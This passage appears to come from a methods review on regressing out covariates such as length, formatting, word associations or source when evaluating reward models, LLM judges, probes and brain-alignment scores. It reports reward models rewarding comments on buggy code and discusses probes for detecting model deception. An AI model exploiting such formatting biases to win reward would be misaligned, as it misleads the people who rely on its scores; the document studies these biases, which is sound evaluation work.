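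Whether correction helps also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to correctness, and measured the share of the five best answers that each judge's rankings identified. The correction raised this share by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheaper judges, although only two had enough data for the gain to be statistically significant. Most stronger judges already identified all five answers without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, the correction lowered the share from 0.93 to 0.87.

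### How RewardBench's length control reversed the confound

Researchers can also control for length when they build a benchmark. RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), RewardBench is designed so that the answer marked as better is never longer than the other, so that a reward model can't succeed by favoring length.

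The preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, so the data don't always follow this rule. But the constraint still reversed the confound. Always picking the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs, regardless of what the answers contain. A reward model that has learned to prefer shorter answers therefore gets an undeserved advantage.

Chen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given both answers in a pair, the classifiers picked the preferred one in 62.4% of RewardBench pairs. They reached 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels come from human votes. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this is because surface features influence the voters or because their definition of a leaky benchmark is incomplete. This is another reason to be cautious about using agreement with human rankings to validate a length correction.

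The classifiers did worst on RM-Bench, at 54.7%. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles that differ in length and formatting, and pairs every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one. The better answer is therefore longer in some pairs and shorter in others. A reward model that favors longer answers does well on the first group and badly on the second, which exposes the bias without any regression.

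### A test that changes only the comments

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested residualization on scores where they knew which differences mattered. For each of 353 short programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, they prepared a correct solution, the same solution with a small bug that made it fail its unit tests, and copies of both with a docstring (a description of what the function does) and comments added. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so any effect they have on the score is unrelated to whether the program works.

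A public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored all the programs. Adding comments raised the reward by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. Without comments, correct code scored only 0.158 higher than buggy code. The reward model scored a terse correct program higher than a commented buggy one in 50.7% of problems, no better than chance.

Weon and Kang then regressed the reward on nine features of the code's format, including its length, the number of comments and whether it had a docstring. They predicted the reward for all versions of a problem using a regression fitted only on other problems. Subtracting these predictions from the actual rewards lowered the effect of comments by 0.124 for correct code and 0.119 for buggy code, leaving effects statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between correct and buggy code changed by less than 0.01. The preference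 for terse correct code over commented buggy code rose from 0.507 to 0.586, while the preference for commented correct code over terse buggy code fell from 0.615 to 0.550.

The gap between correct and buggy code stayed stable because each correct program had a buggy partner with almost identical formatting, so the regression subtracted almost the same amount from both. Weon and Kang point out that this design practically guarantees a stable gap. The result is therefore not evidence that residualization generally preserves differences in quality.

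Correcting for length alone made the main bias worse. The next table shows how much each addition changes the reward in a slightly larger design, which also includes programs with a single comment line and no docstring.

| Addition to the code | Raw | Length removed, linear | Length removed, boosted trees | Nine format features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment, correct code | −0.227 | −0.170 | −0.128 | −0.018 |
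| Docstring and comments, correct code | +0.083 | +0.620 | +0.334 | −0.035 |
| One comment, buggy code | −0.199 | −0.141 | −0.084 | +0.018 |
| Docstring and comments, buggy code | +0.154 | +0.682 | +0.415 | +0.035 |

Adding a lone comment to a program lowers the reward model's score, while adding a docstring raises it, although both make the program longer. Weon and Kang argue that a single slope for length can't fit both responses. The correction also raised the scores of longer programs, so the fitted slope must have been negative. Yet among versions of the same program, the longest got the highest reward on average. The negative slope therefore probably comes from differences between problems, perhaps because harder problems need longer programs, which get lower rewards. If so, a regression across all the programs would correct for added comments using a slope that reflects differences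 in difficulty.

The results of the nine-feature correction also depended on the style of comment. Weon and Kang applied it, without refitting, to the same programs with three other kinds of added text. For correct code, one effect changed from −0.159 to +0.195, another shrank from −1.150 to −0.185, and the third grew from −0.340 to −0.695. The first of these styles was nearly identical to the original on the measured features but moved the reward model's score in the opposite direction, so no correction based on those features could have been right for both.

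### Better on the hard cases, worse overall

Most datasets lack pairs that differ only in format, so Weon and Kang also tested residualization on ordinary data, including questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. A small model scored how relevant each sentence in a passage was to a question, and the correct sentence was the one that contained the answer. The surface features were the sentence's words, its length, the question's length and the word overlap between the two. Weon and Kang fixed their whole procedure before computing any scores.

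They first trained a classifier to find the correct sentence from length and overlap alone, then collected the examples it got wrong. On these examples, residualizing the relevance scores raised their agreement with the labels, measured by AUC, from 0.706 to 0.882. Across all the examples, residualizing lowered agreement from 0.932 to 0.836.

Errors in individual labels don't fully explain the improvement. When Weon and Kang chose the difficult examples using one annotator's labels and measured agreement with other annotators' labels, the gain was 0.155, compared with 0.176 before. But the choice of examples favors the correction. Surface features point to the wrong answer in these examples, so subtracting anything that correlates with those features tends to help. In a simulation where the score didn't depend on the surface feature, residualization raised agreement on such examples from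 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered overall agreement from 0.973 to 0.748.

The overall loss on SQuAD makes sense because a sentence that repeats the question's words is often relevant to it. A user cannot keep the gain and avoid the loss by correcting only the difficult examples, because identifying them requires the labels. Weon and Kang tried correcting the examples that the surface classifier marked as likely answers, which requires no labels, but agreement on those examples fell from 0.912 to 0.812. The corrected scores were also worse at ranking sentences within a question. Using the same procedure on two other datasets, DuoRC and Natural Questions, they again found a gain on difficult examples and a loss overall.

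### When length and quality are entangled

Weon and Kang simulated scores to find where the correction starts to do harm. Each score was the sum of quality, 1.2 times a surface feature, and noise. Regressing out the feature raised agreement with the true labels from 0.783 to 0.951 when quality and the feature were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8.

As the surface feature becomes more correlated with quality, the raw score becomes more accurate because it relies on that feature. The residualized score becomes less accurate because residualizing removes more of the quality signal. As in the earlier worked example, 36% of the signal's variance is left at a correlation of 0.8. The residualized score is uncorrelated with the surface feature in every case, so checking for that correlation doesn't show how much of the quality signal was lost.

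Weon and Kang also defined checks to run before any correction. The surface features must predict the labels with an AUC of at least about 0.65 and explain at least 5% of the variance in the score. The score must also be clearly less accurate on the examples that the surface classifier gets wrong. The table shows a second run of the simulation, whose results differ slightly from the first.

| Correlation of quality and surface feature | AUC of surface feature | All checks pass? | Change in agreement, difficult examples | Change in agreement, all examples |
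|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | No | +0.061 | +0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.581 | No | +0.550 | +0.115 |
| 0.4 | 0.669 | Yes | +0.561 | +0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.715 | Yes | +0.568 | −0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.863 | Yes | +0.583 | −0.191 |

The correction fails the checks where it helps most and passes them where it does the most damage, because the checks require the surface feature to predict the labels, and a feature that correlates strongly with quality predicts them very well. The gain on difficult examples doesn't reveal the damage either, since it stays large as the overall result gets worse.

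The less biased a score is, the lower the correlation at which correction becomes harmful. That threshold is 0.49 in this simulation, where the surface feature has a weight of 1.2, but it falls to 0.28 if the weight is 0.4. Correcting a mildly biased score helps less, so a smaller loss of signal cancels the benefit.

Weon and Kang found similar damage when three Claude models graded the MBPP programs. In the balanced data, the judges' scores had no detectable overall dependence on format. Weon and Kang then selected programs so that the correct ones were more often commented. The format features now predicted the judges' scores, but only because they predicted correctness. When comments and correctness were perfectly correlated, Claude Opus 5 ranked the correct program above the buggy one 97.9% of the time before residualization and 70.5% after. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 50.1%,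 which is chance.

The checks rejected all of these samples, but not because they detected the entanglement. Some samples with a strong correlation still had difficult examples to test, and the judges remained accurate on those examples, so the checks found no error to correct.

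## What remains when word associations, groups or sources are removed?

Deleting the comments from a program doesn't change what it does, so comments and correctness are separable, at least in principle. Other covariates are harder to separate from the target property. A language model learns a town's location from the words people write about it, so a researcher who removes what those words predict may also remove the location.

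### Places and dates without word associations

Barenholtz also reanalyzed the claim that Llama-2 represents where places are and when people lived, using the coordinates of 39,585 places and the years of death of 37,539 historical figures. Llama-2-7B processed each name on its own, and a linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from the activation at the name's last token. On new places, the probe's R squared was 0.88 for both coordinates. Predicting from the average of static vectors for the words in each name gave an R squared of 0.47 to 0.59.

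Barenholtz then regressed the static vectors out of the activations, fitting the regression only on the training places, and trained a new probe on the residual.

The new probe's R squared was between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the set of static vectors. For year of death, R squared fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33. The subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations.

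Two null controls test other explanations for the drop in the probe's score. Removing so much variance might lower any probe's score, so the variance-matched null removes random directions until the same share of the variance is gone. The regression itself might also cause the drop, perhaps by fitting noise, so the shuffled null repeats the regression with each static vector assigned to the wrong place. This keeps everything about the vectors except their link to the places. Neither null changed the probe's score much.

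The drop therefore depends on matching the static vectors to the right places. But neither control correlates with the things the real vectors correlate with, so the controls can't show what the vectors and the activations have in common. The nulls used in erasure experiments have the same limitation.

The size of the drop is also less informative than it looks. After the subtraction, the residual activations are uncorrelated with the static vectors, so in a least-squares prediction their contributions add up:

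R² (activations and static vectors together) = R² (static vectors) + R² (residual activations)

Barenholtz found that adding the static vectors to the full activations raises R squared by at most 0.01, so the left side of the equation is about 0.88. Subtracting the 0.47 to 0.59 that the static vectors score alone leaves 0.29 to 0.41, close to the reported 0.27 to 0.39. The equation is exact only on the data used for fitting, and these scores are for new places. We could have predicted the drop from the original scores without running the removal. The drop would be about the same size whether the model had a map of the world or only a large collection of word associations.

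### Why removing the country improves the order within it

Barenholtz also removed group membership by regressing the activations on a code for each place's country. This is roughly the same as subtracting each country's average activation. The table shows how well a new probe did after each removal. The within-country correlation measures how well its predictions order places in the same country.

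| Removed from Llama-2-7B's activations | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country, then static vectors | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country, then random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

Removing the country brings R squared almost to zero, yet the new probe orders places within a country better than the original one did. R squared falls because 96% of the variance in latitude is between countries and only 4% is within them. Once every country has about the same average activation, a linear probe can't predict the differences between countries, so it can explain at most the remaining 4%. A within-country correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of that 4%, which gives an R squared of about 0.01.

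The rise in the within-country correlation is another case of suppression. It happens because getting the country right accounted for almost all of the reduction in the original probe's training error. Suppose one feature of the activations gives the average latitude of a town's country, plus a little noise that varies from town to town. Suppose a second feature gives the town's position within the country, with enough noise that it correlates at 0.55 with the true position. The best probe puts a large weight on the first feature, which also adds that feature's noise to its predictions. If latitude has a total variance of 1, noise with a variance of 0.02 in the first feature lowers the within-country correlation from 0.55 to 0.34. Once the country averages are removed, the first feature contains only noise, so a new probe gives it no weight.

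The activations therefore contained the finer ordering, and the original 0.35 understated it. Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage over static vectors lies mostly in placing names in the right country, but this argument relies on within-country correlations from the original probes. A fair comparison would also remove the country from the static vectors and then refit a probe to them.

The last two rows of the table show that word associations also account for some of the finer ordering. Removing what the static vectors add beyond the country lowers the correlations by 0.09 and 0.14, while removing random directions with the same variance lowers them by 0.01. Most of the ordering remains after both removals.

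For historical figures, the groups were centuries, which account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Removing the century took out less than 4% of the variance in the activations but reduced R squared from 0.78 to zero. There was little ordering within centuries to uncover, as the within-century correlation was 0.12 before the removal and 0.13 after.

### A map or word associations?

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that Llama-2 has learned only which words occur together. Names that occur near "ucla" get a western longitude, and nothing in the network works like a map. The second is that text conveys geography through word associations. Neighboring towns share a climate, a language and institutions because they are close together, and the model learns a town's location from what people write about these things. Word associations are then a mediator between location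 and activations, so removing them is overcontrol if the question is whether the activations represent location.

Barenholtz looked for the words whose static vectors are most similar to those of place names in each direction. Southern names are closer to "dengue", a tropical disease, so latitude helps to explain that association. Eastern names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which probably reflect who writes about those places in English. Regressing out the static vectors removes both kinds of association, although a geographer would want to keep the one with dengue.

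Static vectors can also contain much more geographic information than the averages suggest. An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached an R squared of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2 was still more precise, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The 0.79 could equally support the view that the model has only associations or the view that associations contain the map.

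A harder test leaves a whole continent out of the probe's training. If a representation contains a linear map of the world, the probe should still locate places on that continent. Every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average coordinates. This is evidence against a single linear map, though perhaps not strong evidence, because the Americas lie west of nearly all the other places and a probe trained without them has to extrapolate a long way. With whole periods of history held out, Llama-2 reached an R squared of 0.19 for year of death, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

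Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a model of the world, and writes that, without further tests, "a probe result is consistent with both readings". The removal does support the narrower conclusion that Llama-2's activations contain information about location that averages of fixed word vectors don't.

### Removing words before predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare language models with brains. They fit a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a model's activations, then measure its accuracy on new text, which is often called brain alignment or a brain score. To test whether some property contributes to the alignment, they regress it out of the activations and measure the alignment again.

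Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, used this method to look for meaning that goes beyond individual words. For example, readers of "Mary finished the apple" understand that Mary ate the apple, though none of the words means "ate". They took the vector that the language model ELMo computes for a stretch of text and regressed out the vectors of the individual words. They then used the residual to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a novel one word at a time. Nine people read it during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and eight during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks magnetic fields.

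The full vectors predicted fMRI activity in all eight language and meaning regions examined, but the residual predicted it only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. In MEG, the full vectors made significant predictions, but the residual made none at any sensor or time. Both results held when GPT-2 replaced ELMo. Toneva and colleagues conclude that MEG can't detect the brain's representation of composed meaning, perhaps because that representation doesn't depend on neurons firing in synchrony.

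The residual may not contain enough of the composed meaning to support that conclusion. The word "apple" already makes eating likely, so a regression on the word vectors removes part of the idea of eating from the sentence's vector. The residual keeps only the part of the composed meaning that the word vectors don't linearly predict. Toneva and colleagues were looking for this part, as they define it, so the method suits their question. But the MEG result shows only that they couldn't detect this part. The predictable part of the composed meaning could still contribute to the MEG signal, along with the words themselves.

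Regressing out words can also remove too little. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, examined evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. A word's vector can predict brain activity from before the word begins, which earlier researchers took as a sign that listeners had already activated its meaning. Schönmann and colleagues reproduced this result in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. But a word's vector also predicted the sounds that came before the word in the audio, which can't anticipate anything. The vector predicts those sounds because neighboring words are related.

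Schönmann and colleagues then regressed the previous word's vector out of each word's vector. The residual could no longer predict the previous word's vector, but it still predicted the previous word's sound. The residual for "Holmes" still identifies that word, and in these stories the sound of "Sherlock" often comes just before it. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the variables in the regression. The sound of a word isn't a linear function of its vector, so regressing out the previous word's vector leaves much of the relationship between the residual and the previous word's sound.

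### Removing sounds can remove words

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, removed simpler properties, such as the number of letters and the sounds in each two-second stretch of a story, from the representations of five language models. Three of the models process text (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two process recorded speech (wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper). Six people read and listened to the same stories during fMRI.

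In the brain regions that handle language whether people read or listen, the text models kept most of their alignment after the removal, while the speech models' alignment fell to chance. Removing only the phonological features, which describe the speech sounds, reduced wav2vec 2.0's alignment there by 80% to 100%. Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack the kind of meaning these regions process.

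One of their results suggests another explanation. Removing diphones (pairs of adjacent speech sounds) from BERT also lowered its alignment in the language regions by 20% to 40%, even though BERT processes only text. Oota and colleagues suggest that diphones identify short words and that BERT's activations contain brain-relevant information about those words. If so, removing diphones also removes some information about words. The same could happen in a speech model, where information about words and sounds is probably harder to separate. The fall to chance therefore shows that the speech models' alignment is linearly predictable from sound, but not how much of it came from words that the sounds identify.

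Later work attributes the drop to the sound features alone. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) removes low-level features in the same way to estimate their "impact" on alignment, and describes a large impact in the language regions as undesirable. That description is fair if sound is only a nuisance, but spoken words consist of sounds, so removing sound features may also remove information about the words.

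Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, looked for word information in wav2vec 2.0 and a similar speech model, HuBERT. In the best layers, a probe could identify which of 8,217 words a short frame of speech belonged to with over 90% accuracy. But a model that encodes only phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, could also identify many words. Huo and Dunbar therefore regressed the phoneme in each frame out of the activation, and in other versions the surrounding two or three phonemes. They warn that this can leave some phoneme information behind or remove more than phonemes. They worry mainly about the first error, since removing too much would make the word information harder to find.

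Avoiding both errors was difficult because some words, such as "I" and "a", are a single phoneme long. If the regression includes frames from these words, it removes the words as well. Huo and Dunbar left these frames out when fitting the regression, and did the same for two- and three-phoneme words in the other versions. The table shows the drawback of leaving them out when removing single phonemes.

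| Phoneme probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original activations, middle layers of HuBERT | 77–87% |
| After removal, without one-phoneme words | 27–29% |
| After removal, with one-phoneme words | Below 16% |
| Always guessing the most common phoneme | 11.6% |

A fair amount of phoneme information remained when Huo and Dunbar excluded whole words from the regressions. When they included whole words in the regressions on two or three phonemes, the word probe became much worse at identifying words of that length or shorter.

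In HuBERT's first stage, before the transformer layers, the removal even made phonemes easier to detect, raising accuracy from 46% to 78%. Like Oracle LEACE, the subtraction depends on the label, so it can introduce new differences between phonemes.

Words remained decodable after all these removals. Even with three phonemes regressed out, the probe scored well above the baselines in the best layers for words of three to six phonemes. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models encode words partly independently of the local sounds. They acknowledge that the models might instead combine sounds from a longer stretch of speech without representing the word as such.

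How much to remove also depended on the task. Huo and Dunbar used HuBERT's activations to divide recordings into words and group repetitions of the same word, without a transcript. They scored the groups by how much the phonemes of words in the same group differed, so a lower score is better. Removing single phonemes improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463, but removing three-phoneme sequences worsened it to 0.556. Removing the sequences took away information the task needed, because sequences of sounds help to show where words begin and end.

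### Concreteness in human judgments

Researchers can compare language models with people's judgments as well as with their brain activity. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) asked 40 German speakers which of three nouns was least like the other two. The answers covered all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns and gave a similarity score for every pair. The researchers correlated these scores with the similarities between the nouns' vectors in five language models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec.

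Regressing concreteness (high for "table", low for "justice") out of the vectors lowered the correlations by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling lowered them by less than 7.6%. Iaia and colleagues conclude that models match people on concreteness but not on the other dimensions.

The choice of nouns may account for some of this difference. Iaia and colleagues included concrete and abstract nouns, and frequent and infrequent ones, but matched them on length and spelling. A property that hardly varies can't explain much agreement, so the small effects of removing length and spelling are weak evidence that these properties matter little, as they acknowledge for features such as word length. The small effect of removing frequency is more informative, although the nouns didn't cover its full natural range. About four fifths of the alignment remained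 after the 20.6% drop, which suggests that people and models also agree on aspects of meaning that the study didn't name.

It is also hard to say that concreteness itself was responsible. Among the 40 nouns, concreteness correlates at 0.93 with imageability, which is how easily a word brings an image to mind, so regressing out one would remove about 86% of the variance in the other. Removing imageability did lower the alignment of four of the five models, though by less than removing concreteness. The concreteness ratings used for the removal were also predicted by a computer from word vectors, so the regression may have removed other properties of those vectors too.

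### Sentence length and position

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) examines why activations from untrained language models, whose weights are random, predict brain activity better than chance. Some researchers had suggested that the architecture itself is brain-like. The study used fMRI data from people reading short passages, with nine participants in one experiment and six in another.

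Two simple features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, accounted for 98% and 100% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. The network encodes length partly because researchers sum its activations over all the tokens in a sentence. Each token's activations have a positive average component, so longer sentences get larger sums. It is hard to argue that this effect is part of how brains understand language, so length is a clear nuisance variable here.

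The trained network is a more difficult case. The table shows how much of its brain score each set of features accounts for.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Feghhi and colleagues conclude that features without context explain most of GPT2-XL's score on these data. This is evidence against using the score to show that brains and language models process context in the same way. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) comments that such findings, if correct, undermine the claim that current brain scores reveal a shared mechanism. But the second row includes word meanings, which are part of language rather than a nuisance variable, and this is easy to miss in a summary such as "81% explained by simple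 features".

The percentages also attribute all the variance that the simple features share with GPT2-XL to the simple features. If we reverse the calculation using the published averages, GPT2-XL accounts for roughly 84% of what length, position and word vectors explain in the first experiment and 67% in the second. As in the reading-time data, the shared variance is attributed to whichever predictors come first in the analysis. Feghhi and colleagues had a reason to put the simple features first, since a simple explanation is preferable when it predicts equally well. That is a reason to withhold the claim about context, but it doesn't show that GPT2-XL's contextual information is irrelevant.

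In a second dataset, electrodes recorded brain activity while people read eight-word sentences, and a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of GPT2-XL's score. Feghhi and colleagues cite earlier work on the same recordings suggesting that the positional signal probably reflects the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. If so, position is a proxy for the process researchers want to study, and controlling for it removes some of the signal from that process.

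### What does a shared source carry?

Probes for truth or deception often use examples from several sources, such as different datasets, authors or language models. If some sources contain more true statements than others, a probe can rely on the source. Balancing the sources or subtracting their averages prevents this, but the differences between sources can include useful information as well as formatting.

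Suppose half the statements in a dataset come from an encyclopedia, where 90% are true, and half from a forum, where 30% are true. One probe detects only the source. Another responds only to truth. Its score is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows each probe's AUC.

| Probe detects | All statements | All statements, source averages subtracted | Statements from the same source |
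|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truth only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The wrong probe does better on the raw scores. Subtracting the source averages corrects this but also penalizes the truth probe, which never used the source. Its scores fall by 0.9 on average for true statements from the encyclopedia and by only 0.3 for false statements from the forum, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.4. Comparing statements only with others from the same source avoids this loss.

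Whether the source-only probe's 0.81 is an artefact depends on what the researcher wants to know. An encyclopedia's editors remove false statements, so a reader who recognizes its style has good reason to believe what it says. If the question is whether a network represents how trustworthy a text is, the 0.81 may be the finding, and both controls would hide it. If the probe has to detect lies told by a single model, the source never varies, so the 0.81 is irrelevant.

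The same is true when the source is the language model that wrote an answer. Smaller models wrote most of the rejected answers in Long-form RewardBench. These models may have a recognizable style, but they also tend to make more mistakes. Removing the model's identity therefore removes some real differences in quality, while leaving it in lets a probe score well by recognizing their style.

Feghhi and colleagues found that features encoding only a sentence's source passage and which sentences are close to it in time predicted fMRI activity better than GPT2-XL did when the data were shuffled. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the training set. With this shuffling, the features accounted for 82% and 63% of GPT2-XL's score in the two experiments.

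Sentences in a passage share a topic, which is part of their meaning. The brain scans for those sentences also resemble each other because they were taken close together in time, whatever the text was about. Regressing out the passage would have removed both similarities. Feghhi and colleagues instead kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set. A model could no longer benefit from the timing, but it could still benefit from the topic, because each experiment included three or four passages on every topic. The change also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, so that the middle layers scored best instead of the early and late layers, which had scored best with shuffled data.

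A shared source is harder to deal with in Barenholtz's comparison of places, because Wikipedia supplied both the place names and the text for the article vectors. A link between the articles on two neighboring towns follows an editorial convention, but it also reflects the fact that they are neighbors, so the convention's effect can't be removed without also removing geographic information. Only some places have an article vector, and the effect of that selection is easier to check. Barenholtz found these places easier to locate with every representation he tested. Llama-2's R squared was 0.89 and 0.90 for places with an article vector but only 0.70 and 0.71 for the rest. Restricting the comparison to places with a vector is fair to both methods, but it overstates how well either would locate places in general.

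## Does a signal that survives removal owe nothing to the covariate?

A control can remove too little as well as too much. Researchers often conclude that a probe can't be relying on length if it still works after they remove length. That follows only if the edited data no longer contain length in any form the probe can use, which several common removal methods don't guarantee.

### Removing the wrong direction

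Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied how language models weigh conflicting sources. The models read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as a company's customer retention. One source backed its estimate with either a suitable statistical method or technical terms that didn't fit the task. Pradhan and Goley trained a probe on the activations of OLMo 3.1 32B to distinguish these two kinds of message. When trained on one subject (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested on another, the probe had an average AUC of 0.92.

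Prompts with the misapplied jargon were shorter, and prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.81 across the three subjects. Pradhan and Goley therefore fitted a regression to predict length from the activations, treated its weight vector as the length direction, and projected that direction out. A new probe on the projected activations reached an AUC of 0.79. They conclude that the activations encode "substantial information beyond prompt length".

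Projecting out a regression's weight vector doesn't generally achieve linear guardedness, the condition that no linear predictor of the covariate beats a constant guess. An orthogonal projection achieves it only if it removes the direction given by the covariances between length and each activation dimension. The regression's weight vector can point in a different direction, as can the weight vectors of INLP's classifiers.

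Suppose two features of the activations each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5. Their covariances with standardized length are 0.6 and 0. The best linear prediction of length is 0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, which has an R squared of 0.48. The second feature gets a nonzero weight even though it is uncorrelated with length, because subtracting it removes some of the noise in the first. The weight vector points along (2, −1), while the covariance vector points along (1, 0).

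Projecting out (2, −1) changes the covariances with length as follows:

1. The part of (0.6, 0) that lies along (2, −1) is (0.6 × 2 + 0 × −1)/5 times (2, −1), or (0.48, −0.24).
2. Subtracting this from (0.6, 0) leaves (0.12, 0.24).

Both covariances are nonzero, so length can still be decoded linearly, with an R squared of about 0.05. Projecting out (1, 0) instead would have left only the second feature, which contains no linear information about length.

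The remainder is small here, but it can be large when the activations store length more than once. If one feature equals length and another equals length plus noise with variance 0.25, the regression puts all its weight on the first. Removing that direction lowers the R squared for length only from 1 to 0.8.

In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a decoding probe is a regression that predicts a property from activations, and an encoding probe is one that predicts activations from the property. For a single covariate, the encoding regression gives the covariance direction. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) notes that the equivalent for categories is the difference between their average activations.

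Incomplete removal is easy to miss without retraining the probe, as Jiang found in small networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed estimated language directions from models' activations on mathematics problems. The original probe's accuracy fell close to chance in some settings, but a retrained probe identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy in every setting tested.

The score of 0.79 therefore doesn't measure how much length information Pradhan and Goley removed. Their venture-capital prompts provide better evidence against the length explanation. Length alone had an AUC of 0.49 on those prompts, so a probe that only detected length should have scored near chance. Yet probes trained on marketing and public health scored 0.84 and 0.83 before any removal.

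### Nonlinear traces

A probe can still use length even after a complete linear removal. Suppose one activation dimension is high for both very short and very long prompts. If lengths are symmetric around their average, this dimension has zero correlation with length, so regressing out length leaves it unchanged. If models do best on problems of medium length, a linear probe could predict success from this dimension alone, and its accuracy would be due entirely to length.

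This probably doesn't explain Di Cicco's result, since flexible models given only prompt length predicted success no better than a simple one.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much can survive the removal of one direction. They examined word vectors from which earlier researchers had removed a gender direction, based on differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". They took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. Clustering the vectors into two groups without labels separated the two sets with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after.

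Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gender-associated words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell only from 98.25% to 88.88% after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias.

The clustering algorithm in their experiments assigns each word to the nearer of two centers, so the boundary between its clusters is linear. That boundary still separated the words with 92.5% accuracy, so the experiments don't show that the remaining information was nonlinear. This is partly another case of removing too few directions. The words were also the most strongly associated ones in the vocabulary, so the percentages would probably be lower for typical words.

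Linear guardedness also allows a linear score to have an AUC above chance, which is easy to mistake for a failed removal. He and colleagues point out that AUC depends on ranking, so equal group averages don't make every linear score uninformative by that measure. Suppose a feature is 0 for every encyclopedia answer, 1 for 90% of forum answers and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, but a random forum answer scores higher on the feature than a random encyclopedia answer 90% of the time.

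Nonlinear erasers can remove more, but usually without a proof that the removal is complete. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove a concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller in more capable models, whose representations separate the concept better from other information.

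A high score after removal may also apply to only a small part of the property's original variation. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a network on molecules written as strings of symbols. A molecule's number of heavy atoms has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of its string. After they removed what string length and three similar covariates predicted, a linear probe explained 66% of the remaining variation in atom count, and a small neural network explained 93%. But if the relationship with length is roughly linear, only about 5% of the original variance remained. Elabid and colleagues sensibly list atom count among the confounded properties.

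### When removal writes the covariate back in

Weon and Kang found a case in which residualizing a classifier's scores made surface features easier to detect. The scores were probabilities on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A second classifier made a yes-or-no decision using surface features alone. Weon and Kang tested how well a random forest, a nonlinear model, could recover that decision from the first classifier's probabilities. Its AUC was 0.581 before residualization and 0.827 after. A linear model's AUC fell from 0.627 to 0.451.

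Weon and Kang suggest that this rise happened because almost all the original probabilities were extreme, with 54% below 0.05 and 40% above 0.95. Suppose the surface features predict a probability of 0.7. Subtracting this prediction turns a score near 0 into about −0.7 and a score near 1 into about 0.3. Either result indicates that the surface prediction was high, as the table shows. A trace left over from the original score couldn't explain the rise.

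| Score after residualization | Number of examples | Surface classifier decides "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 to −0.50 | 319 | 93.1% |
| −0.50 to −0.15 | 878 | 26.0% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 196 | 26.5% |
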